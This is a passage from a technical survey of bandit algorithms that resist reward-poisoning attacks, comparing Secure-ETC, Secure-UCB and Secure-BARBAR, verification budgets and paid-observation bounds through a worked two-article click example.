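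The 2022 algorithm therefore verifies every reward while it explores, then plays one arm and ignores the rewards, which makes it an explore-then-commit algorithm. It differs from the successive elimination version of Secure-ETC only in how it picks arms during exploration and when it stops exploring. Both resist attacks in the same way. The attacker can alter only rewards that the learner ignores, so the learner makes the same choices it would make on clean data.

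A wrong commitment would also be permanent, but the proof shows that this is so unlikely that it hardly affects expected regret.

The text around the 2022 pseudo-code still describes the 2021 test for admitting unverified rewards. An implementer should follow the pseudo-code, because the constants in the 2022 proof apply to averages computed from verified rewards alone.

### Theorem 3 and its proof

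Theorem 3 of the 2022 version, restated in the appendix as Theorem 6, gives the guarantee. There are numerical constants c₂, c₃ and c₄ such that, whenever T is at least c₂ log T/Δ_min², where Δ_min is the smallest gap,

expected number of verified rewards ≤ c₃ × Σ log T/Δ_i²,

regret ≤ c₄ × Σ log T/Δ_i,

whatever the attacker does. Both sums run over the suboptimal arms.

The proof starts from the width of the bonus. In nearly every run, each verified average stays within half a bonus of its true mean throughout. If the learner chooses a worse arm i, that arm's index is at least as high as the best arm's. Arm i's index is at most μ_i plus one and a half bonuses, and the best arm's index is at least μ*. One and a half bonuses must therefore cover the gap, which is possible only while

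N_i ≤ 900 log T/Δ_i².

The learner never skips verification on a worse arm. It skips only when the chosen arm has more than 1200 log T/g² verified rewards, and g is at most Δ_min, so a worse arm would need more than 1200 log T/Δ_min² of them. But the learner stops choosing a worse arm i after about 900 log T/Δ_i² verified rewards. All wrong choices therefore happen in verified rounds, and the regret is at most Σ 900 log T/Δ_i plus a small constant.

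The last step is to bound how often the algorithm checks the best arm. Once the best arm has 1200 log T/Δ_min² verified rewards, the index rule guarantees that every worse arm i has at least 25 log T/Δ_i². With this many, the narrow intervals are short enough that g is at least 0.2·Δ_min. The best arm's number of verified rewards then cannot go much above 1200 log T/(0.2·Δ_min)².

This last step requires a run long enough for the best arm to collect that many verified rewards, allowing for the rounds spent on the worse arms. In the running example, this takes up to 2100 log T/Δ² rounds, or about 725,000, so a million visitors are just enough.

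The regret bound in the example is about 62,200 clicks, nearly five times the typical loss but still below the maximum of 200,000. The verification bound is much weaker. Rangi and colleagues show that the expected number of verified rewards is at most

1200 log(2T)/(0.2·Δ)² + 900 log T/Δ²

plus a few more. For a gap of 0.2 and a million visitors, this comes to 11.2 million, or eleven times the number of visitors. A learner that verified everything would satisfy it.

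The bound grows like log T, so it falls below T in a long enough run. With a gap of 0.2, the two are equal at about 13.2 million visitors. The site needs about 150 million visitors before the bound guarantees that it checks at most a tenth of its visits.

Most of the slack comes from the last step of the proof, which guarantees only that g is at least 0.2 times the gap. In a typical run g reaches 0.83 times the gap by the time the learner stops verifying. Since the required count depends on 1/g², this difference alone accounts for a factor of about 17.

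### Where the 664,000 checks come from

The typical number of checks is also very large, about a thousand times the 660 in the leading-order lower bound. Most of them contribute nothing to the decision, because nearly 99% come after the narrow intervals of the two articles separate, at about 8,500 rounds. By then the verified rewards already identify the better article almost with certainty.

The learner continues because it has no explicit commitment step. It always plays the arm with the highest index, and with such a wide bonus, that can be a worse arm long after the intervals have separated. Skipping verification is safe only when the top arm has more verified rewards than a worse arm could collect, so the threshold of 1,200 has to exceed the 900 from the proof.

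The learner can avoid this problem by committing to the arm with the highest lower end as soon as g is positive, whatever the indices are at that moment. This change is not in the paper, but Hoeffding's inequality justifies it. The probability that any of the narrow intervals ever misses its true mean is at most 2K/T⁵, and if none does, an arm whose lower end lies above every other arm's upper end must be the best. With this change, the site checks about 8,500 visits and loses about 700 clicks, even with the original bonus.

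With this change, the width of the bonus becomes a setting that the designer can choose. Let the bonus be ρ times the half-width of the stopping interval. For two arms, UCB keeps the two indices nearly equal, and the learner stops when the intervals separate. Solving these two conditions gives

N_worse = 12 log T/(Δ²·(1 + 1/ρ)²), N_best = 12 log T/(Δ²·(1 − 1/ρ)²).

| Bonus relative to stopping interval | Checks, worse article | Checks, better article | Total | Clicks lost |
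|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the articles | 4,140 | 4,140 | 8,290 | 830 |
| 11.5 (the paper's constants) | 3,510 | 4,970 | 8,480 | 700 |
| 4 | 2,650 | 7,370 | 10,000 | 530 |
| 2 | 1,840 | 16,600 | 18,400 | 370 |
| 1.5 | 1,490 | 37,300 | 38,800 | 300 |

A very wide bonus outweighs the averages, so the learner alternates between the two articles. With a narrower bonus, it checks the better article more and the worse one less, which lowers regret but takes more checks in total. If the bonus is only as wide as the confidence interval (a ratio of 1), the learner never stops checking, because UCB checks the worse article only until its bonus has shrunk to about the size of the gap, and at that width the two articles' intervals still just touch.

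All these counts are higher than necessary because the stopping intervals are so wide. If the half-width is √(log T/N) instead of √(3 log T/N), every number in the table falls to a third of its value, and the probability of a wrong commitment is still at most 4 in a million.

The original bonus of √(400 log T/N) is even more cautious. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a verified average is off by at least half this bonus is at most 2/T²⁰⁰. The 2021 version uses the same constant, but its bonus also has to cover errors from unverified rewards, which don't arise in the 2022 algorithm.

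### The reason for preferring Secure-UCB

Secure-ETC may, with small probability, keep exploring until the end of the run, which is why Rangi and colleagues prefer Secure-UCB. But Secure-UCB also keeps exploring until the end, and at much larger gaps than Secure-ETC does. If the best arms are tied, g stays at 0 except with tiny probability, so Secure-UCB verifies every round. If they are close, g is positive but too small for any arm to reach the required count.

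For two arms, Secure-UCB typically needs about 1,920 log T/Δ² verified rounds before it commits, so in a run of a million rounds it can commit only if the gap Δ is above about 0.16. Secure-ETC with separate intervals can commit at any gap above about 0.013. The next table compares the two methods at several gaps.

| Gap | Visits checked, Secure-ETC | Clicks lost | Visits checked, Secure-UCB | Clicks lost |
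|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 426 | 107 | 106,000 | 5,050 |
| 0.2 | 3,060 | 306 | 664,000 | 12,600 |
| 0.1 | 13,400 | 670 | 1,000,000 | 16,800 |
| 0.05 | 58,300 | 1,460 | 1,000,000 | 14,500 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,500 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

At a gap of 0.01, Secure-UCB does slightly better than Secure-ETC. Both methods verify all million visits, but Secure-ETC splits the visitors evenly between the articles, while Secure-UCB shows the better article somewhat more often. UCB exploration therefore has an advantage when the arms are hard to separate. However, a site that verifies every visit could do better still by running ordinary UCB, which has a smaller bonus, on the verified rewards.

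Theorem 3 doesn't cover near ties either, because it requires T to be at least c₂ log T/Δ_min². For an exact tie, no horizon is long enough to meet this condition. So the possibility of exploring until the horizon ends is no reason to prefer Secure-UCB, and with the published constants it favors Secure-ETC.

### The 2021 version and its use of unverified rewards

The 2021 algorithm keeps two averages for each arm, one of verified rewards only and one that also includes some unverified rewards. It uses the first to estimate the gaps and the second to compute the index. The bonus depends only on the number of verified rewards, so an attacker cannot shrink it by supplying false data.

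The rule for when to verify is the same as in 2022. When the learner does not verify, a further test decides whether the observed reward r may enter the arm's second average. Let N be the number of rewards already in that average, P the number of these that are unverified, and L the sum of the unverified ones. The learner admits r if

(P + 1 + L + r)/(N + 1) ≤ G/20,

where G is the larger of two gap estimates, one for the arm itself and one for the smallest gap. The left side limits how far unverified rewards can move the average, so even if every admitted reward is false, the two averages differ by at most a twentieth of the estimated gap.

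This makes unverified rewards harmless by limiting them to a very small effect on the estimate. When the learner first skips verification in the running example, the better article has about 601,000 verified rewards, and the limit is 0.166/20 = 0.0083. On clean data, the test admits about 3,000 more rewards, or half a percent of the total, which barely improve the estimate. The test is also slightly biased against clicks, because a click adds 2 to the numerator and a non-click adds only 1. Close to the limit, the learner therefore accepts non-clicks and rejects clicks.

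The attacker can still use this opening. If they report no click whenever the site shows the better article, about 5,000 zeros pass the test, and the article's average falls from 0.7 to about 0.694. The two indices were almost equal, so this small drop puts the worse article on top. The worse article's count is far below the threshold, so the learner resumes verifying and shows it about 2,500 more times before its index falls below the better article's again. The attack adds about 500 lost clicks to the original 12,600.

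The 2021 version can therefore return to an abandoned arm, unlike a plain explore-then-commit method. But it can do so only in response to unverified rewards, which the attacker controls.

Leaving them out also tightens the bounds. In the 2021 proof, the limit on checks of a worse arm is 1,111 log T/Δ² instead of 900 log T/Δ², because the index has to allow for the error of a twentieth of a gap. The guaranteed value of g is a tenth of the smallest gap instead of a fifth, which makes the bound on checks of the best arm four times as high. In the running example, the 2021 verification bound is about 44 million and falls below the number of visitors only once there are about 56 million.

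### The 2021 simulation

The simulation in the 2021 version uses two arms that pay 0 or 1, with means 0.5 and 0.7, the same click rates as in the running example. Rangi and colleagues ran Secure-UCB, ordinary UCB and BARBAR (the randomized learner designed for weak attackers), first on clean data and then under the attack that reports 0 whenever the learner picks the better arm.

On clean data, Secure-UCB and UCB had similar regret, and BARBAR's was higher. Under attack, the regret of UCB and BARBAR grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Secure-UCB's stayed logarithmic. Secure-UCB made about the same number of verifications with the attack as without it, but its regret was somewhat higher, as one would expect from a learner that accepts some false zeros.

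BARBAR's failure here is weak evidence against it, because its guarantee does not cover attackers who see the chosen arm before altering the reward, as this one does. The experiment supports the claim that a learner with verified rewards can withstand an attack that defeats one without them, but it shows little about how many verified rewards are needed.

The description of the experiment omits the horizon, the number of repeated runs, and whether the learner used the constants 400 and 1,200 from the pseudo-code. With these constants, two arms and a gap of 0.2, Secure-UCB verifies every round unless the horizon is above about 640,000. In a shorter run, it would resist the attack because the attacker could never alter a reward that the learner uses. The number of verifications would also be the same with and without the attack, regardless of how good the stopping rule is.

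The similar regret of Secure-UCB and UCB on clean data is also hard to reconcile with the published constants. By a similar calculation, Secure-UCB should lose over four times as many clicks as UCB in 10,000 rounds and over twenty times as many in a million. The results might look similar if the run was very short, if the experiment used smaller constants, or if BARBAR's much larger regret set the scale of the plot.

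The 2021 version has no results for Secure-ETC, the natural comparison. A more informative experiment would report regret and the number of verified rewards for both methods at several gaps, including one near zero. It would also include an attacker who knows about the test for unverified rewards.

### Explore-then-commit and UCB on clean data

A better-known reason to prefer UCB to explore-then-commit is that it can have lower regret even without attacks. Companies often use explore-then-commit when they run an A/B test on two website layouts and then keep the winner. Garivier and colleagues compared this approach with *fully sequential* learning, in which the learner may switch between layouts at any time. For two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, they found the lowest possible long-run regret for each type of learner. The table gives it in multiples of log T/Δ.

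| Type of learner | Gap unknown | Gap known |
|---|---|---|
| ETC, number of tests fixed in advance | not logarithmic | 4 |
| ETC, data decide when to stop | 4 | 1 |
| Fully sequential | 2 | 1/2 |

Each lower bound has a matching algorithm. For example, when the gap Δ is known, the best explore-then-commit learner uses Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* to decide whether the gap is +Δ or −Δ. It pulls the arms in turn and stops exploring once n·Δ times the difference between their average rewards reaches log(TΔ²), where n is the number of pulls of each arm. A fully sequential learner still has only half that learner's regret.

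They attribute this to the learner having to commit. An ETC learner cannot switch away from an arm that looked good at first but later gives disappointing rewards. But their definition of ETC also requires the learner to alternate between the two arms while it explores, and this restriction produces the factor of 2.

A fully sequential learner plays the better arm almost all the time, so its estimate of that arm's mean is very accurate, and it needs only about 2 log T/Δ² tests of the worse arm. A learner that alternates between the arms has equally uncertain averages for both. This doubles the variance of their difference, so the learner needs twice as many tests of the worse arm.

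If an ETC learner could use any sampling rule before it stops exploring, UCB would count as an ETC learner that explores until the last round. No lower bound for ETC could then exceed the one for all learners. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) gets the optimal constant for two arms with a learner that explores, commits, explores again and commits again. So a learner can avoid the factor of 2 without reconsidering its choice in every round.

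These constants describe the limit as T grows, and shorter runs can look different. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* reports that the regret of asymptotically optimal algorithms stayed below the limit at every horizon in its tests on published data. In the running example, ordinary UCB and a simple ETC learner both lose about 550 clicks on clean data, because both use cautious intervals, which affect the loss more than the factor of 2 does.

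### What remains of the advantage under attack

On clean data, the fully sequential learner gets an accurate estimate of the better arm with no extra work. Under attack, it has to verify every reward that goes into that estimate. The learner can still return to the other arm if the one it chose seems to perform poorly, but an attacker can make the chosen arm look as bad as it likes by reporting zeros, so the learner needs verified rewards to decide whether to switch.

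When the gap is unknown, the advantage therefore becomes the trade-off between regret and checks in the earlier lower bound for two arms with normally distributed rewards, 1/w_best + 1/w_worse ≤ Δ²/(2 log T). To bring regret down to (2 + ε) log T/Δ for some small ε, the learner has to verify the better arm at least

w_best = (2(2 + ε)/ε) × log T/Δ²

times. For ε = 0.2, which is within 10% of the best possible regret, this is 22 log T/Δ², compared with 4 log T/Δ² in the design with the fewest checks. The number grows without limit as ε shrinks. A learner can thus get as close as it likes to the best clean-data constant with a logarithmic number of checks, but it cannot reach that constant without more than order log T.

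If the gap is known, the same argument gives the same trade-off, with regret between 1/2 and 1 times log T/Δ.

For the two articles, the total advantage is about 34 clicks and requires more than 7,000 extra checks. To gain it, the learner only has to check the leading arm more often before it commits, as a UCB exploration rule does, and doesn't have to be fully sequential.

The published version of Secure-UCB samples this way, checking the better article 9.5 times for each check of the worse one. But its regret is about 183 log T/Δ, so a factor of 2 makes no practical difference.

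### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the three procedures for two arms. Here, Secure-ETC refers to successive elimination with separate intervals, and the lower half of the table gives figures for the running example.

| | Secure-ETC | Secure-UCB, 2021 | Secure-UCB, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of regret | log T/Δ | log T/Δ | log T/Δ |
| Order of verified rewards | log T/Δ² | log T/Δ² | log T/Δ² |
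| Typical long-run regret | 2 log T/Δ | about 183 log T/Δ | about 183 log T/Δ |
| Typical long-run number of checks | 4 log T/Δ² | about 1,920 log T/Δ² | about 1,920 log T/Δ² |
| When verification stops | one arm is left | the top arm's count passes the threshold, but checks can resume | the top arm's count passes the threshold, for good |
| Unverified rewards | ignored | a few enter the averages | ignored |
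| Effect of an attack on choices | none | small | none |
| Needs T in advance | yes | yes | yes |
| Proven limit on regret | 1,340 clicks | 76,800 clicks | 62,200 clicks |
| Proven limit on checks | 13,400 | 44 million | 11.2 million |
| Typical regret | 306 clicks | 12,600 clicks, or 13,100 under attack | 12,600 clicks |
| Typical number of checks | 3,060 | about 664,000 | 664,000 |

(Secure-ETC's proven limits hold in almost every run, while those for Secure-UCB are for averages.)

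Both methods require the horizon T as an input. When the horizon is unknown, Rangi and colleagues suggest combining Secure-UCB with the doubling trick. As with Secure-ETC, doubling the horizon with full restarts loses the logarithmic order of the regret, while squaring the horizon keeps it.

Secure-UCB probably wouldn't need restarts if log t replaced log T in the index, the intervals and the threshold. The learner would then resume verifying occasionally as t grows, which would make it a true UCB method. This is the most natural way to benefit from building verification into UCB, but Theorem 3 does not cover it. The benefit would be modest, because Secure-ETC can extend its horizon and keep its old verified rewards with about 50 extra checks in the running example.

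A site with two articles should use Secure-ETC, preferably with Chernoff's stopping test, which reduces the number of checks to about 1,000. UCB exploration with an explicit commitment step is worth considering when a wrong choice does much more harm than a check. In a clinical trial, for instance, looking up a few thousand more patient records may well be better than giving more patients the inferior treatment. The published version of Secure-UCB is a poor choice in both situations.

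## What to do when verified rewards are rationed

Secure-ETC and Secure-UCB use the data to decide how long to keep verifying, and when two articles are nearly tied, they may verify every visit. A site with a fixed audit contract can't do this. Suppose it can verify at most B rewards and the attacker has unlimited contamination. With two articles, a million visitors and B = 1,000, the site can still find the better article reliably if the gap is 0.1 or more. At smaller gaps it may lose about 5,000 clicks, and no method can guarantee a loss below about 2,600 clicks.

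### The loss a cap makes unavoidable

Theorem 4 of Rangi and colleagues states that a learner limited to B verified rewards, with B at least K, has worst-case regret of at least

c·T·√(K/B),

where c is a numerical constant. The proof constructs a problem in which one arm, picked at random, pays 1 with probability 0.5 + ε, and all the others pay 1 with probability 0.5. In every round that the learner does not verify, the attacker reports the result of a fair coin flip. Unverified rewards then look alike for all arms, so the learner can find the better arm only through its B verified rewards.

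The proof compares this problem with a reference problem in which every arm pays with probability 0.5. Each verified reward from the better arm provides a KL divergence of about 2ε² between the two. *Pinsker's inequality* turns this into a limit on how differently the learner can behave in the two problems. In the reference problem no arm stands out, so on average over the K possible positions of the better arm, the learner chooses that arm in 1/K of the rounds. The verified rewards can raise this share to at most about

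1/K + 1.07·ε·√(B/K).

Rangi and colleagues set ε = 0.25·√(K/B), which makes the second term 0.27. With two arms, the learner chooses the better one in at most 77% of rounds and loses ε in each of the others. For B = 1,000 and a million visitors, ε is 0.011 and the learner loses at least 2,600 clicks.

Rangi and colleagues conclude that a learner cannot fully recover the worst-case order of regret unless B grows in proportion to T. On clean data, the best worst-case regret is of order √(KT), and T√(K/B) is that small only if B is of order T.

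### Fixed gaps and gaps that shrink with the budget

This is consistent with the earlier result that order log T verified rewards are enough. That result holds for a fixed gap as T grows, while the gap in Theorem 4 depends on the budget. By the leading-order formula, a site would need about 221,000 verified rewards to separate two articles with a gap of 0.011 as reliably as Secure-ETC does. With a budget that large, Theorem 4 would apply with a smaller gap.

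Rangi and colleagues leave open whether a gap-dependent lower bound holds under a cap. The comparison of two problems used earlier to show that verification is necessary gives one for the running example. Let the second problem swap the two click rates. A verified reward contributes at most 0.087 to the evidence, so in at least one of the two problems the regret is no lower than

0.2·(T/8)·exp(−0.087·B).

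The unavoidable loss is about 320 clicks with 50 checks and about four with 100. For a fixed gap, this loss falls exponentially as the budget B grows, but the worst-case loss falls only like 1/√B.

The next table shows what 1,000 checks achieve. The better article keeps its click rate of 0.7, while the other article's rate varies. The site checks 500 showings of each and then commits to the one with more clicks. Error probabilities come from the normal approximation. The last two columns repeat the figures for Secure-ETC with separate intervals and no cap.

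| Gap | Chance of choosing the worse article | Clicks lost, 1,000 checks | Clicks lost, no cap | Checks, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 1 in a billion | 100 | 306 | 3,060 |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 93 | 670 | 13,400 |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 2,300 | 1,460 | 58,300 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 4,900 | 4,030 | 403,000 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 3,700 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 49% | 490 | 500 | 1,000,000 |

At gaps of 0.1 and above, the capped learner does better than the uncapped one, whose confidence intervals are wider than a million visitors require. The cap does the most harm at gaps between about 0.01 and 0.05. At smaller gaps, the site's choice is close to a guess, but a wrong choice loses little.

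These losses are modest because the run is short. With the same 1,000 checks and a hundred million visitors, the worst-case loss grows a hundredfold, to about 540,000 clicks. UCB's worst-case bound on clean data grows only from 10,500 to 121,000. A site that expects much more traffic should therefore plan more checks.

### A capped explore-then-commit rule

The simplest rule that respects the cap, shown in the table, is to verify B/K rewards from each arm and then commit to the arm with the highest average. It nearly matches Theorem 4 for any number of arms.

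Let n = B/K. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of a worse arm i reaches that of the best arm with probability at most exp(−nΔ_i²). Now set x = √(log K/n). If the learner commits to an arm with a gap of at most x, it loses at most x per round. An arm with a larger gap adds at most Δ_i·exp(−nΔ_i²) to the expected loss per round, which is no more than x/K. All these arms together add at most another x. The tests themselves lose at most B, so

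regret ≤ B + 2T·√(K log K/B).

Apart from the term B, this exceeds the lower bound only by a constant and a factor of √(log K). For two articles, the normal approximation gives a much better figure. The most damaging gap is about 0.75/√B, and the loss there is about 0.17·T/√B. With 1,000 checks that is 5,400 clicks, roughly twice the lower bound. (It is slightly more than the largest value in the table because clicks vary most when both rates are near 0.5.)

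The site doesn't have to use the whole budget. It can run Secure-ETC as before, preferably with Chernoff's stopping test, and add a second stopping condition. When the next pass would exceed B, it commits to the surviving arm with the highest average. If the gap is large, it stops early and saves the remaining checks. With more than two arms, the number of tests per arm then depends on the data, and the straightforward proof has log T in place of log K.

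This version also keeps the earlier recovery result if the cap grows a little faster than log T. If the cap is (log T)², for example, the learner finishes its tests within it for every fixed gap once T is large enough, and its regret is then logarithmic. If the cap is a fixed multiple of log T, this holds only for gaps above some threshold.

Using the whole budget at the start is safe here because every visitor faces the same problem. Efroni and colleagues studied learners with a hard cap on reward queries and found that a greedy learner, which queries whenever it can, does surprisingly well when everything is random. But it can have regret of order T if an adversary controls the contexts (the kinds of situation the learner meets). A site might use all its checks on desktop visitors and have none left when mobile visitors with different tastes arrive. Their remedy is to query only while the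 confidence interval is wider than 1/√B. For B = 1,000, this is 0.032, close to the gaps at which the table shows the budget is no longer enough.

### Choosing the budget when each check has a price

Often the limit is a matter of money, and the designer can choose B. Let each check cost as much as p lost clicks. For two articles, the total loss at the most damaging gap is about

p·B + 0.17·T/√B.

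The first term grows with B and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

B = (0.17·T/(2p))^(2/3).

At this point the site spends half as much on checks as it loses in clicks, and the total is 3pB. The table leaves out the few clicks lost during the tests.

| Price of a check, in clicks | Best cap | Spent on checks | Clicks lost at the worst gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41,600 | 416 | 830 | 1,250 |
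| 0.1 | 8,970 | 897 | 1,790 | 2,690 |
| 1 | 1,930 | 1,930 | 3,870 | 5,800 |
| 10 | 416 | 4,160 | 8,330 | 12,500 |

The best B should be a cap on the number of checks, with early stopping allowed, because it is chosen for a gap that the site may not have. If the gap is 0.2 and each check counts as one lost click, Chernoff's test would stop after about 1,020 checks.

For K arms, the same calculation gives a total of order (pK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so the total quadruples when the run is eight times as long. This explains the second half of Theorem 4, that regret plus the number of verifications is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. Rangi and colleagues give no separate proof of it. For a learner with a fixed budget B, it follows from adding B to the bound T√(K/B) and minimizing over B. Uncapped Secure-ETC does much worse by this measure, since it verifies all T rewards when the arms are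 tied.

If one article costs more to check than the other, the site should check the cheaper one more often. The precision of the comparison depends on the sum of 1/n over the two articles, where n is the number of checks on each article. The least expensive way to reach a given precision is to make each article's number of checks inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per check. If one article costs ten times as much to check as the other, the site should check it about a third as often.

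### Bandits with paid observations

The T^(2/3) rate was known before anyone applied it to poisoning. In *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014) studied a learner that can observe the rewards of any number of arms each round and pays c per observation. The rewards need not come from fixed distributions. They gave an algorithm with regret, including payments, of order (cK log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √(T log K), and proved that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

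*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph et al., 2023) proves a lower bound on regret of order c^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for arms with fixed distributions, so random rewards are no easier than adversarial ones in this respect. The learner in that paper sees no reward unless it pays to observe it, and under the attack in Theorem 4 an unverified reward is equally uninformative.

Two of their algorithms deal with the same decision as the capped rule. Fixed-N buys a number of observations that depends only on the horizon, the price and the regret constant of the underlying algorithm, and its formula has the same form as the one for B above. Worth-it-Width stops when it has separated the arms or when no rival can beat the current choice by more than

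w = (8c·log(2KT/δ)/T)^(1/3).

To separate two arms with a gap of Δ, the learner needs up to 8·log(2KT/δ)/Δ² verified observations of an arm, while choosing the wrong arm loses at most TΔ. The loss from checking equals this maximum at Δ = w, so a smaller gap isn't worth resolving. In the running example, where each check loses one click and δ = 0.01, w is about 0.054. The idea is sound, but the confidence intervals are very cautious. If the articles are tied, Worth-it-Width makes about 108,000 checks before it stops, whereas the simple capped rule makes 1,930.

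Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved more generally, in *The Price of Knowledge*, that no learner can achieve lower regret plus payments than the best learner that explores first and then commits. Given any learner that mixes paid and unpaid rounds, we can simulate it, play all its paid rounds first in their original order, then pick one of its unpaid choices at random and repeat it until the end. The original learner learned nothing from its unpaid rounds, so moving them changes neither what it learns nor its expected loss.

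This construction uses exactly as many verified rewards as the original learner, so it also works under a hard cap on their number. When the attacker can make every unverified reward uninformative, a designer who knows the horizon loses nothing by considering only explore-then-commit methods. The exploration phase can still use any sampling rule, including UCB.

Schur and colleagues also cover prices that differ between arms. If the arms are independent, the sum of the prices replaces cK in their worst-case lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with a few thousand rounds, their two algorithms did better than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width, partly because they can learn about one arm from similar ones. Fixed-N's loss also grew faster with the horizon than the other methods' losses, which Schur and colleagues attribute to its fixed number of observations. This is another reason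 to treat B as a cap rather than a quota.

For fixed gaps, the total is logarithmic again. Schur and colleagues prove that any learner that does well on every problem with normally distributed rewards of variance σ² must lose at least

2σ² log T × (sum of (Δ_i + c_i)/Δ_i² over the worse arms + c*/Δ_min²)

in the long run, where c_i is the price of observing arm i and c* that of observing the best arm. The last term pays for confirming that the best arm really is best. With two arms and equal prices, this bound is up to a factor of 2 too low, because it leaves out alternatives in which both means differ at once.

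*Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends these rates to learners that see some information about each visitor before choosing. With d kinds of visitor, each with separate preferences, the lower bound becomes (cKd)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so having ten kinds rather than one roughly doubles the unavoidable loss.

### When the attacker is limited too

So far the learner has gained nothing from unverified rewards. If the attacker's total contamination is at most C, most of these rewards may be genuine, and a learner that ignores them wastes data.

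We can find out how much contamination makes them useless by changing the attack in Theorem 4. The coin flips alter about half of all unverified rewards, but the attacker doesn't need to alter that many. To make a click rate of 0.5 + ε look like 0.5, it is enough to delete a share ε of the better arm's rewards. This takes an expected contamination of at most εT, about 11,200 deleted clicks when B = 1,000. With a smaller C, the attacker can hide a gap of C/T instead. The argument in the proof then shows that regret is at least of order

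min{C, T√(K/B)}.

This version doesn't appear in Rangi and colleagues' paper, and its limit on C holds in expectation. It gives a target for algorithms that combine verified and unverified rewards.

### Secure-BARBAR

Rangi and colleagues' algorithm for this situation, Secure-BARBAR, assumes a weak attacker, who must choose the alterations before the learner draws its arm. It follows BARBAR, the randomized learner that works in epochs, and uses the verified rewards to keep each estimate within bounds.

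1. Each arm receives an allowance of B/K verified rewards, and all gap estimates start at 1.
2. In each epoch, the learner plans how often to choose each arm and draws arms at random, as BARBAR does.
3. Whenever it draws an arm with some allowance left, it verifies the reward. The average of all the verified rewards from arm i is the arm's verified mean.
4. At the end of the epoch, the learner averages all the rewards it observed from each arm during that epoch, verified or not.
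5. If this average is too far from the verified mean, the learner replaces it with the nearest value it allows. The permitted distance is (previous gap estimate)/16 + √(log(2/β)/(2B/K)), where β is a chosen probability of error. An average made up entirely of verified rewards stays as it is.
6. The learner uses the corrected averages to compute new gap estimates and begins the next epoch.

Suppose B = 1,000 and β = 0.01, so that each article has 500 verified rewards and the square root is 0.073. The better article has a verified mean of 0.7 and a previous gap estimate of 0.125. In the next epoch, an attacker pulls its observed average down to 0.45. Plain BARBAR would rank it below the other article, which has an average of 0.5, and use that ranking to plan the next, longer epoch. Secure-BARBAR lets the estimate differ from the verified mean by at most 0.081, so it records 0.619 and still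 ranks the better article first.

The fence cannot guarantee the correct ranking when the gap between two articles is smaller than the fence's width. If the other article's click rate were 0.65, the better article would still rank second with a recorded value of 0.619. The verified mean may also be off by chance, so the proof guarantees only that each estimate differs from the true mean by at most a sixteenth of the gap estimate plus twice the square root.

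### What Theorem 5 guarantees

Theorem 5 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ − β, the regret of Secure-BARBAR against a weak attacker is of order

K·min{C, T/√(B/K)} + Σ log T/Δ_i,

where both terms carry further logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know C. When C is small, this is the same as BARBAR's guarantee. When C is large, the fence limits the damage, and regret stays below the order-C barrier that applies without verification. Compared with the lower bound above, the first term is too high by a factor of about K.

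(The proof limits the error of each verified mean to probability β separately. With K arms the failure probability should therefore be Kβ + δ, which changes only a logarithm in the bound.)

The last line of the proof contains an additional B that the theorem omits. It comes from a separate first phase, in which the learner verifies each arm B/K times before the epochs begin. In the pseudo-code, the learner instead verifies within the epochs, but the round count still starts at B, as if the first phase had already taken place. An implementer has to choose between a separate phase and verification within the epochs.

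With a small budget, it hardly matters whether the learner verifies rewards in a separate phase or within the epochs. For two articles and δ = 1/T, the first epoch shows each article about 20,000 times, so 500 checks of each fit easily into rounds that the learner would play anyway. A separate phase for these checks adds 100 lost clicks at a gap of 0.2. With a budget of 100,000 it would add 10,000, which could be most of the avoidable loss if the attacker did very little. Verifying within the epochs is better with a budget that large, because the learner shows an article that looks bad less often in later epochs. The additional B is probably unnecessary for this version, since its verified rounds already count as part of the epochs, but Rangi and colleagues do not prove this.

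The constants are too large for practical use with a million visitors. The proof multiplies C by 256K, so for two articles this term alone exceeds the largest possible regret once C reaches about 390. With B = 1,000, the other part of the minimum is more than four million times T. One factor of λ, the constant of about 20,000 in BARBAR's plans, can be removed because each epoch contains at least λ rounds, so fewer epochs fit. Even then, the bound is over a hundred times T. Secure-BARBAR also has the same long early epochs that make BARBAR lose about 94,000 clicks in this example before any attack begins.

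The capped explore-then-commit rule is a simpler alternative. Its worst-case regret is about T√(K log K/B) + B, with small constants, even against strong attackers with unlimited contamination. It therefore achieves the second term in Secure-BARBAR's minimum without the extra factor of K. Secure-BARBAR's advantage is the first term, which improves the regret bound when contamination is far below T√(K/B), even if the learner didn't know this in advance.

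### Strong attackers

Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for strong attackers but do not prove it. They would add verified rewards and the fence to Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm that Bogunovic and colleagues designed for them. The regret would then be of order min{C, T/√B}·log T, up to further logarithmic factors, but only if the learner knows C. The formula must be missing a term for clean data, because as written it gives zero regret when C is zero.

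If C is known, a designer can get the same order of regret without a new algorithm. Widening the confidence intervals by C/N gives regret of order KC plus the clean term, while the capped rule gives T√(K log K/B) + B. The designer can calculate both and use the method with the lower figure. With C = 1,000 and two articles, the learner with widened intervals loses at most about 10,400 clicks at the most damaging gap. The capped rule does better with more than about 270 verified rewards, so in a run of this length even a modest budget is a good reason to ignore the unverified rewards.

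Rangi and colleagues leave the case of unknown C open and ask for a method whose regret is lower than order C². The capped rule already achieves this for large C, because its regret doesn't depend on C. With 1,000 checks, its worst-case regret of 5,400 clicks is below C² whenever C is above about 73. It is harder to keep regret near C when the contamination is small, without knowing that it is small. Wang and colleagues showed that, without verification, this is impossible for a learner with logarithmic clean regret.

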